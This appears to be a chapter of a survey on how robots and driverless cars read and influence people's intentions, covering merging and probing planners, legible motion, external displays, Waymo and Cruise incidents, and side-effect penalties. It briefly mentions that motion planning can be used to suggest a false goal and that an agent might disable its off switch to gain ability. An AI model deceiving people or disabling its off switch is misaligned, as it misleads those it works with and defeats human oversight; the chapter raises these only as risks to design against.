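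Sadigh and colleagues describe a planner that merges ahead of another vehicle because it predicts that the driver will brake, whereas a conventional planner treats the vehicle as a moving obstacle and merges behind it. In other cases, the car blocks two lanes to move a driver into a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver goes first. These maneuvers emerged from the optimization, and the researchers did not program them. A user study suggested that the car could change people's behavior as intended.

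Merging ahead is safe only if the driver responds. Suppose a driverless car merges behind a truck and matches its speed of 20 meters per second. The driver behind the car is 20 meters back and traveling at 25 meters per second. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds has 12.5 meters left and can brake gently, at 1 meter per second squared. One who looks down for four seconds hits the car at a relative speed of 18 km/h. Under RSS, with the values used earlier, the gap would have to be 52 meters and the merging car would be responsible for the crash.

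This is close to the approach Trautman rejected, in which the robot chooses and everyone else adapts. The planner accounts for the driver's interests, but once a car has pulled in ahead, braking is nearly always better for the driver than crashing, so the planner can take space from almost anyone who is paying attention. The driver has not agreed to this, gains nothing from it and may not have seen the car. A confidence estimate like those described earlier could detect that the driver isn't braking, but only after the merge has begun. Backing up at an intersection is easier to defend if nobody is behind the car, because the other driver benefits and loses little by missing the hint.

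People may also do much of the collision avoidance without this showing in a robot's success rate. Day and Karamouzas (2024), in *A Study in Zucker*, had six students walk around a robot 42 centimeters tall. Sometimes it anticipated their movements, and sometimes it drove straight ahead. The researchers found no significant difference in the students' safety or efficiency between these ways of driving. Six people are too few to rule out a difference, but one explanation is that the students compensated when the robot drove straight ahead. They also responded differently to the robot than to other people when a collision was imminent, so a model of how people avoid each other may be wrong about how they avoid a robot at that point.

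A machine can count on people's cooperation to make progress without depending on it for safety. The cafeteria robot's reactive planner had a top speed of 0.3 meters per second, and at that speed the robot could stop in half a second, after traveling about 8 centimeters. It could therefore drive toward a closed gap and still stop if nobody moved. The merging car can't do this, because braking would only make the inattentive driver hit it sooner and harder.

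## Making the agent readable and testing what people intend

People can make room for a machine only if they can tell where it is going. A car or robot can show them through its movement or a display. It can also make a small move and watch how they respond, as a human driver does by edging forward at a junction.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls a robot's motion *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it early. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a bottle that stands next to a cup. A straight reach is predictable, but its start reveals little about the goal because the hand is moving toward the cup almost as much as toward the bottle. A legible reach swings out to the bottle's side first, which is less efficient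 but soon rules out the cup. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

The legibility of a movement that lasts T seconds is a weighted average,

L = ∫ P(G | path up to t)·f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

taken from t = 0 to T. P is the probability that an observer who has seen the path up to time t would give to the true goal G. The weight f(t) = T − t makes early moments count most. The formula for P assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient:

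P(G | path up to t) ∝ P(G)·e^(−(C + V_G(now) − V_G(start))),

where C is the cost of the path so far and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. A goal becomes improbable if the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person is now working out the robot's goal.

In the example, the cup and the bottle are both 40 centimeters in front of the hand, with the cup 10 centimeters to its left and the bottle 10 centimeters to its right. The hand moves forward at a steady rate, and every 5 centimeters of travel adds a penalty of one unit. On the legible path, the hand heads for a point 15 centimeters to the right, reaches it halfway, and then turns in to the bottle. The table shows the probability an observer would assign to the bottle.

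| Progress | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 58% | 72% |
| Half | 71% | 91% |
| Three quarters | 88% | 95% |
| Weighted average | 67% | 82% |

The legible path is only 4.4 centimeters longer, but the formula doesn't penalize bigger detours. A hand that swung 60 centimeters to the right would raise the halfway figure to 98%, though a real observer might decide that the robot had a different goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how far the path could stray from what people expect. In their studies with novices, exaggeration made the goal clearer within that limit, but beyond it the movement confused people and left them less confident that they knew the goal.

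How readable a motion is also depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything. But someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table would hardly notice the robot's hand swinging toward them.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved people's performance in a physical task shared with a robot, and increased their trust and comfort. The thesis also shows that the same mathematics can be used for deception, by finding the movement that best suggests a false goal. People who infer a robot's goals from its movements therefore depend on its designers not to mislead them.

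### Braking as a signal

A car can move in fewer ways than a robot arm, and a pedestrian at the kerb sees it almost head-on, so its main signal is slowing down, which can be ambiguous. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested this in virtual reality. Volunteers stood beside a single-lane road as a car approached at 48 km/h and began to brake 40 meters away. In 24 of every 30 trials, the car braked at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 meters short of the volunteer. In the other six, it braked at 1.52 m/s² to join a queue at a traffic light farther on, and would have passed the volunteer at about 27 km/h.

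Many volunteers crossed as soon as the gap opened, and many others waited until the car had almost stopped. Between those two moments, they started to cross in 21% of trials when the car was yielding and in 11% when it was heading for the queue. They could therefore read the car's braking to some extent, but after a second of braking, the yielding car was only about 3 km/h slower than the other.

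A car can make the difference clearer by braking harder at first. After one second of braking at 4 meters per second squared, the yielding car would be 9 km/h slower than the car heading for the queue. It could then ease off to about 1.7 meters per second squared and stop at the same place. Like the swing of the robot's hand, the harder braking sacrifices a little efficiency to rule out another explanation. It also gives any driver behind less time to react.

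### The ghost driver

People may be able to read a car's intentions from its movements alone, even when nobody is visible at the wheel. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this on the Stanford campus by hiding a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. They fitted the car with sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The driver timed each approach to reach a crosswalk just as a pedestrian was about to cross, and also drove around a traffic circle among cyclists. The researchers filmed 67 people and interviewed 30, of whom 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

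Most people crossed normally, without any replacement for a driver's nod or glance. Only two clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and sometimes moved forward again after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross. These two looked for a driver to resolve the confusion. Other pedestrians slowed or stopped when the car restarted, and one said they tried to cross, saw the car start to move, and stopped to wait.

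Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers may not need to add special signals for most pedestrians. Their evidence comes only from a crosswalk on a Silicon Valley campus, where pedestrians had the right of way and may have been unusually comfortable with new technology. Some were looking at their phones and did not see the car until it was close. Still, the hesitation on the second day suggests that a car that stops should stay stopped until people have finished crossing.

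### Displays on the outside of the car

Many designers want to add lights, text or faces to the outside of driverless cars. Surveys and laboratory studies usually find that people like these displays. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, displays raised the average trust score from 2.97 to 3.72. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 75% of respondents reported more trust in a car with a display and 20% reported less. Displays can also make it clear that a car is yielding. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested paths projected on the ground in front of cars and found that without them, pedestrians sometimes mistook a yielding car for one that had broken down.

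Displays seem to influence people much less on real streets. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the ghost driver experiment at the University of Nottingham with three displays: a pair of eyes with a smile and the words "I'm giving way", a car symbol with text, and a strip of light alone. They analyzed the behavior of 520 pedestrians on video and received 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and only 10 said it had influenced them. Most respondents said they had judged by the car's speed, distance or position.

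Pedestrians looked toward the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face, compared with 1.9 seconds when it had no display. They also took longer to cross, 8.5 seconds instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues attribute the slower crossings to curiosity. Their car gave way to everyone, so the study could not show what happens when a display is wrong.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues could test this because their car sometimes displayed its signal while braking for the queue. Flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let someone go first, made people more likely to start crossing while the car was still approaching. The share who did so rose from 21% to 34% when the car was yielding and from 11% to 17% when it was not. The headlights also led to more collisions than an unfamiliar pulsing light. The analysis excluded one volunteer, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials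 in which it did not yield. The others became more cautious as the experiment went on. The researchers cite an earlier study in which about 30% of people who had learned to rely on a display were hit when it indicated yielding but the car kept going.

Even an accurate display can mislead a pedestrian when there is more than one car. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 45 young adults to cross two lanes of driverless cars in virtual reality, where only the cars in one lane yielded. Some cars displayed what they were doing, such as "Braking", and others displayed instructions for pedestrians, such as "Walk".

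| Displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only, describing the car | 8.9 s |
| Near lane only, instructing the pedestrian | 7.6 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s |

Compared with no display, a display in one lane made people decide faster, but displays in both lanes made them slower. Some participants saw a yielding car's message in the far lane and paid too little attention to the near lane, where the cars were not stopping. The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching those cars and waiting for them. Instructions misled people more often than descriptions, although participants rated instructions as more useful. The instruction "Walk" sounds like it applies to the whole road, but the car displaying it is yielding only in its own lane.

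This favors displays that describe only what the car is already doing. They still won't help everyone. A four-year-old can't read "Braking", a blind pedestrian can't see it, and someone looking at a phone may never look up.

### Moving in order to learn

When a car needs to know what someone else will do, it can choose a movement that will make their intentions easier to see. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) added this goal to the kind of planner they had used for merging. The car keeps a *belief* b, which gives a probability to each possible state φ of a human driver, such as attentive or distracted. The *entropy* of the belief measures how uncertain it is:

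H(b) = −Σ b(φ)·log b(φ).

The car then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where the reward at each step is

H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ·r_goal.

The first two terms give the reduction in uncertainty. The last, r_goal, rewards ordinary good driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the car is waiting at an intersection and its planner assigns equal probability to another driver being attentive or distracted. The uncertainty is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the car stays where it is, both kinds of driver behave the same way, so watching the driver doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Suppose that when the car edges forward, 90% of attentive drivers slow down but only 20% of distracted ones do. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 82% if the driver slows and falls to 11% otherwise. On average, edging forward removes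 0.4 bits of uncertainty, which is a reason to do it even if it doesn't get the car through the intersection any sooner.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in a driving simulator with eight volunteers, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged toward a volunteer's lane, braked in front of them, or edged into an intersection. The car distinguished attentive from distracted drivers more accurately than a version that only watched. When it detected distraction, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed up at the intersection. The researchers had not programmed these maneuvers individually.

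The study had only eight participants, aged 21 to 26, and used a simulator that could not injure anyone. Sadigh and colleagues warn that people may dislike being tested, and that a probe could make a patient driver aggressive. Safety is also only one part of their planner's reward, so if λ is too low, the value of finding out whether a driver is distracted could outweigh the risk of hitting them.

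Later work has not removed these problems. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports better driving with active probing than with passive learning, but only in simulation and with people whose way of responding never changes. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), the planner chooses the car's movements during a lane change by considering both what the other driver's response would reveal and what that driver would infer from the movements. It considers the second because a small movement meant to test the other driver's intentions may look like a decision to merge.

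### When no response means nothing

A lack of response is useful evidence only if an attentive person would have acted differently. An attentive driver will probably slow down for a car edging out, so failing to slow suggests distraction. But a pedestrian standing at a crosswalk may look the same whether they are letting the car go first or have not noticed it.

Suppose a car edges toward a woman holding a phone at the kerb. Its software estimates an 80% probability that she is letting the car go first and a 20% probability that she hasn't noticed it. In the next second, 95% of people who are letting a car go first would stand still, and so would 90% of those who hadn't noticed it. If she stands still, the probability that she is letting the car go first rises only from 80% to 81%. A planner that treated her stillness as permission would be acting on almost no new evidence.

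A person's response to the car can be just as hard to interpret. A blind pedestrian who hears the car creep forward may stop because they can't tell whether it is setting off. A child may freeze, step back or run. The pedestrians who stopped when the ghost driver's car restarted gave way only because the car had interrupted their crossing. If a car learned from this that pedestrians yield when it moves forward, it would be learning to intimidate them.

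An agent can gather some information without needing a person to respond. Near a parked obstacle, for example, a car can slow down and move to where it can see more. The planner by Chen and colleagues favors this kind of movement. It works equally well if the person is blind, distracted or three years old, but it reveals only whether someone is there, not what they will do.

### When a probe is safe

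A probe is safe only if the car can still avoid a collision however the person responds, even if they don't respond. A planner can enforce this by first discarding every movement that fails a test such as passive safety, then choosing the most informative of the rest. The planner then never chooses a movement that fails the test, however informative it would be.

Edging forward at an intersection can meet this condition. A car moving at half a meter per second, with the same brakes and half-second delay as in the earlier examples, stops within 27 centimeters. If it starts 2 meters short of the other driver's path, it can advance about 1.7 meters and still stop before reaching that path, so the other driver passes unharmed even without ever looking up.

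Braking to test the driver behind is riskier, because stopping offers no protection. Suppose the car brakes at 2 meters per second squared for one second and regains its speed over the next. If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by 2 meters. That hardly matters if the gap was 40 meters, but if it was 5 meters, a distracted driver now has only 3 meters left.

A probe can also be dangerous without contact. A cyclist who swerves away from a nudging car may enter another lane, and an older pedestrian who steps back in alarm may fall. The car therefore has to leave enough room that nobody needs to react suddenly, which makes the probe less informative.

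The car gains almost nothing by edging closer to the child at the kerb, because neither stillness nor a step back shows what the child will do next. Slowing down is more useful because it shortens the stopping distance, gives the car longer to watch, and shows any adult nearby that the car may be yielding. But the child may take it as an invitation to run across, so the car has to keep slowing until it could stop in time.

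## What driverless cars on public roads have shown

Driverless taxis now drive among strangers in several American cities every day. Their record shows how well machines cope in practice with people whose intentions are unclear, although it can't show which of the methods described so far produced the results. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because its competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

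### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first two rows of the table were calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

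| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

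The pedestrian figure depends on only seven crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%, which is large even at the low end. The figure has also been stable, as a peer-reviewed study at 56.7 million miles found a 92% reduction in pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

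For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and excluded the 78% that seemed too minor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

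The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method.

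The better safety equipment in newer cars does not seem to explain the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for human drivers in the latest vehicles.

### What the averages leave out

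The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower rate does not make a driverless car "safe". The legal standard described earlier, a careful and competent driver, is higher than this average. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers drive.

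Fatal crashes are too rare for a confident comparison between Waymo and human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but an average human driver would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without one. The independent study also shows little about pedestrians and cyclists, because it includes only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists.

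Some of the reduction in injuries is because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Empty seats do not change the risk to a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues point out that if robotaxis add to traffic, the extra miles could cancel some of the benefit of a lower crash rate.

We can also infer little about other companies from these results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data is missing. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

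The most important limitation for the child at the kerb is that the published categories group all pedestrians together. A car could do very well on ordinary streets and badly outside schools without much effect on the average. It could also take serious risks many times without appearing in the crash statistics, because it hit no one.

### Passing stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In effect, the bus driver signals on behalf of the children. A driverless car that recognizes and obeys this signal does not have to predict whether a child will cross, or even see the child.

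In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing lights and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Its software includes a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove past while the lights were still flashing.

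Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The new software prioritizes waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way.

In these cases, the cars responded to the bus at first, but a prediction about what the bus would do could then override an explicit signal to wait. A planner can prevent this fault by ruling out any movement past the bus before it compares the remaining options. It can keep a probe safe in the same way.

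The violations continued after the update. By mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were using the buses. Waymo had refused a similar request in December because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

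One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

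Stopping and asking was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the car then acted on one person's answer alone. The wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus, a far worse mistake than a wrong "yes", which would only have made the empty car wait briefly. Waymo could require stronger evidence for driving on than for staying put, such as a second person's confirmation.

The query that NHTSA opened in November 2026 is meant to determine whether the recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

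NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, so more incidents could have occurred afterwards than during those two months, even if they had become less frequent. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates. Waymo's reply is incomplete because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

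Waymo has said that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest they may be about ten times worse, though he does not show the calculation there.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is based partly on video from the school and the car.

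At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h) with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

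In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.

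This comparison begins when the girl comes into view. Koopman objects that the model tests how quickly a driver reacts but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the confusion of a school drop-off or taken another route.

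Waymo's own figures support him. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over every meter. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes as much road as braking from 15.9 mph to a standstill:

17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9².

At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked from the same point and just as hard. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 meters) earlier. The calculation is approximate because the speeds are, but it suggests that slowing by 2 mph in advance would have helped the girl more than the car's quick reactions did.

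There was good reason for the car to slow down even if it had not detected the child. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman and colleagues want cars to use cues like these to estimate the risk of a hidden child. NHTSA opened its investigation to determine whether the car was appropriately cautious in these surroundings, and planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools.

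The NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the cause of the collision. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed may matter for deciding who was at fault, but it has little bearing on how fast a car should pass a school at drop-off time, when some children will predictably cross in the wrong place.

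After the collision, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

In the San Francisco collision of October 2023 mentioned earlier, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over without such a check. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped (Fortune, 2024). But its software classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 meters) and severely injuring her.

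The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind this decision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position.

Pulling over clears the lane for other traffic, so it would have been reasonable if the collision had been the minor side impact that the software recorded. But once a car has hit someone, its software's record of what is around it may be wrong, and here the choice of fallback action depended on that record. Staying still would have been tolerable whether or not the record was right. The taxi would have blocked a lane for a while, but it would not have dragged the woman underneath it.

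Regulators were slow to learn that the car had dragged the woman. Fortune reports that in early communications with some of them, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. Lawyers hired by the company interviewed 88 employees and contractors and, by Cruise's account, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not point it out. General Motors shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations in the aftermath.

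### Cars that get in the way

The Cruise taxi and the Waymo cars in the recall did harm or took risks by moving when they should have waited. Moving on had a legitimate purpose, because a driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure can hold up everyone else. The Verge Today lists blocked ambulances among the problems that have damaged the reputation of self-driving cars.

Crash statistics measure this poorly. A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance may delay a patient's care by several minutes without hitting anything. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing hits the Waymo car, because police records do not count vehicles that were not hit. If a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count against Waymo, even if the robotaxi had contributed to it.

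The statistics are more useful for checking whether cautious cars cause other drivers to hit them from behind, as Koopman feared with his example of a robotaxi that brakes too suddenly. The automated vehicle was standing still in 58% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues examined, though most of those incidents were minor. Other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. That estimate is based on only 13 crashes, so the true difference could be anywhere from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Koopman's example therefore does not describe Waymo's overall record, although the reduction is much smaller than the 91% reduction in Waymo cars hitting the vehicle ahead.

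A general instruction to keep out of the way of priority vehicles isn't enough to determine when a car should move. The car should clear the path of an ambulance approaching from behind with flashing lights, but stay where it is for a school bus with flashing lights. If it can't tell which vehicle is present, it risks either delaying a patient or driving past children.

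## Protecting what absent people care about

An agent that keeps a safe distance from people can still harm them by breaking, moving or deleting things they care about, even if they are in another building. A colleague who is asleep cannot object when a software agent deletes their half-finished document as clutter.

Instructions rarely cover what absent people care about. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a parcel doesn't usually tell it not to knock over the vase on the way. Breaking the vase would be a *side effect*, a change that the task did not call for. To avoid side effects, an agent can try to work out what absent people want from the way they left things, or it can limit how much it changes, which doesn't require knowing what they want.

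### Inferring wishes from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

The robot did not see anyone walk. It therefore considers different sets of wishes θ, and calculates how likely people with each set would be to leave the room in its present state s₀:

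P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) · Σ P(path | θ).

The sum runs over every *path* (a sequence of past situations and actions) that ends in s₀. The probability of each action comes from the noisily rational model described earlier.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The direct way takes 4 steps and knocks over the vase, while the way around takes 6. Each step costs her one unit, and β is 1. If she doesn't care about the vase, the probability that she walks around it anyway is

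e^(−6) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) = 0.12.

If Alice would lose another ten units by breaking the vase, she almost always walks around it. If she is indifferent to the vase, she does so with probability 0.12. A robot that starts with even odds and finds the vase intact after one crossing puts the probability that she cares about it at 1/(1 + 0.12), or 89%. If the vase is still intact after three crossings, the probability rises to 99.8%, because an indifferent Alice would have had to choose the longer way three times.

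The sum matters when the robot doesn't know where Alice started. Suppose she was equally likely to have walked along a wall, away from the vase. An indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact 56% of the time, so finding it intact after a single crossing raises the probability that she cares about it to only 64%.

Shah and colleagues found it slow to calculate probabilities for all possible wishes, so their method looks for the most plausible set. They tested it in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds made of squares, where the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted. They compared it with a robot that followed its instructions literally and two that were penalized for side effects. One was penalized for any change to the room, and the other for making situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

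| What Alice wanted | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unbroken vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unbroken toy train, which moves | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| More apples picked | No | No | No | Yes |
| A new battery in the train | No | No | No | Yes |
| An unbroken vase that was never in her way | No | Yes | Yes | No |

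The robot that was penalized for any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's wishes failed only in the last test. Her route had never gone near the vase in that test, so the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot did not know where she had started, it also considered routes on which the vase was in her way, and it left the vase alone.

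Shah and colleagues gave their robot a complete model of how its world worked and a list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by training neural networks to simulate people's actions backward in time. In a simulated environment, the method reproduced a physical skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it.

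Preferences are much harder to infer in homes. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could identify household preferences by watching demonstrations, which provide more evidence than the room alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about sequences. After demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, the model often went straight to cutting.

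### Neglect and injustice

The state of a place also depends on what people were able to do. Shah and colleagues found that when their method wrongly assumed Alice had been active for 100 steps, it inferred from the two apples in her basket that she did not care much about apples. Someone who cared about apples but was ill or had no ladder might leave just as many on the tree. The robot can avoid this mistake only if its model of the past includes the illness or the missing ladder.

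Some people have had no chance to shape the place. If an office has steps at its entrance and no ramp, the method may infer that people there don't mind steps, since they have had years to build a ramp, but wheelchair users who could never get in would disagree. An agent that preserves the building's present state, or infers wishes from it, gives most weight to the people who had the power to change the building.

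The method is more reliable for inferring what to leave alone than what to do. When Shah and colleagues assumed too long a past, the method still usually identified what the robot should *not* do. Wrongly leaving something alone also tends to do less harm than wrongly acting. A robot that wrongly infers that Alice values a vase walks a few extra steps around it, which is less harmful than stripping her apple tree because it wrongly inferred that she wanted the apples picked.

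### Three ways to limit side effects

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, needs no information about anyone's wishes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalize actions that change how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so it probably also affects whatever people really want. The penalty for action a in state s is

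PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where Q_i is how well the agent could do on goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the reward for the task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE is the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since that only increases what it can achieve.

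Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out other tasks. In a world without chance events, the reward at the end of the current task is

β · Σ F(i) · min(γ^n_i, γ^n′_i).

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, n_i is the number of moves the agent would need to complete it, and n′_i is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. The discount γ is slightly below 1, β sets the weight of future tasks, and an impossible task contributes zero.

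The second number, n′_i, stops the agent from interfering with other people. Suppose someone in a restaurant is about to eat a dish of sushi. Without n′_i, the agent could get more reward by taking the sushi away, because future tasks that involve sushi would remain possible. With n′_i, the agent gets no reward for those tasks, since the sushi would have been gone anyway.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the prospects of other people. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

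γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

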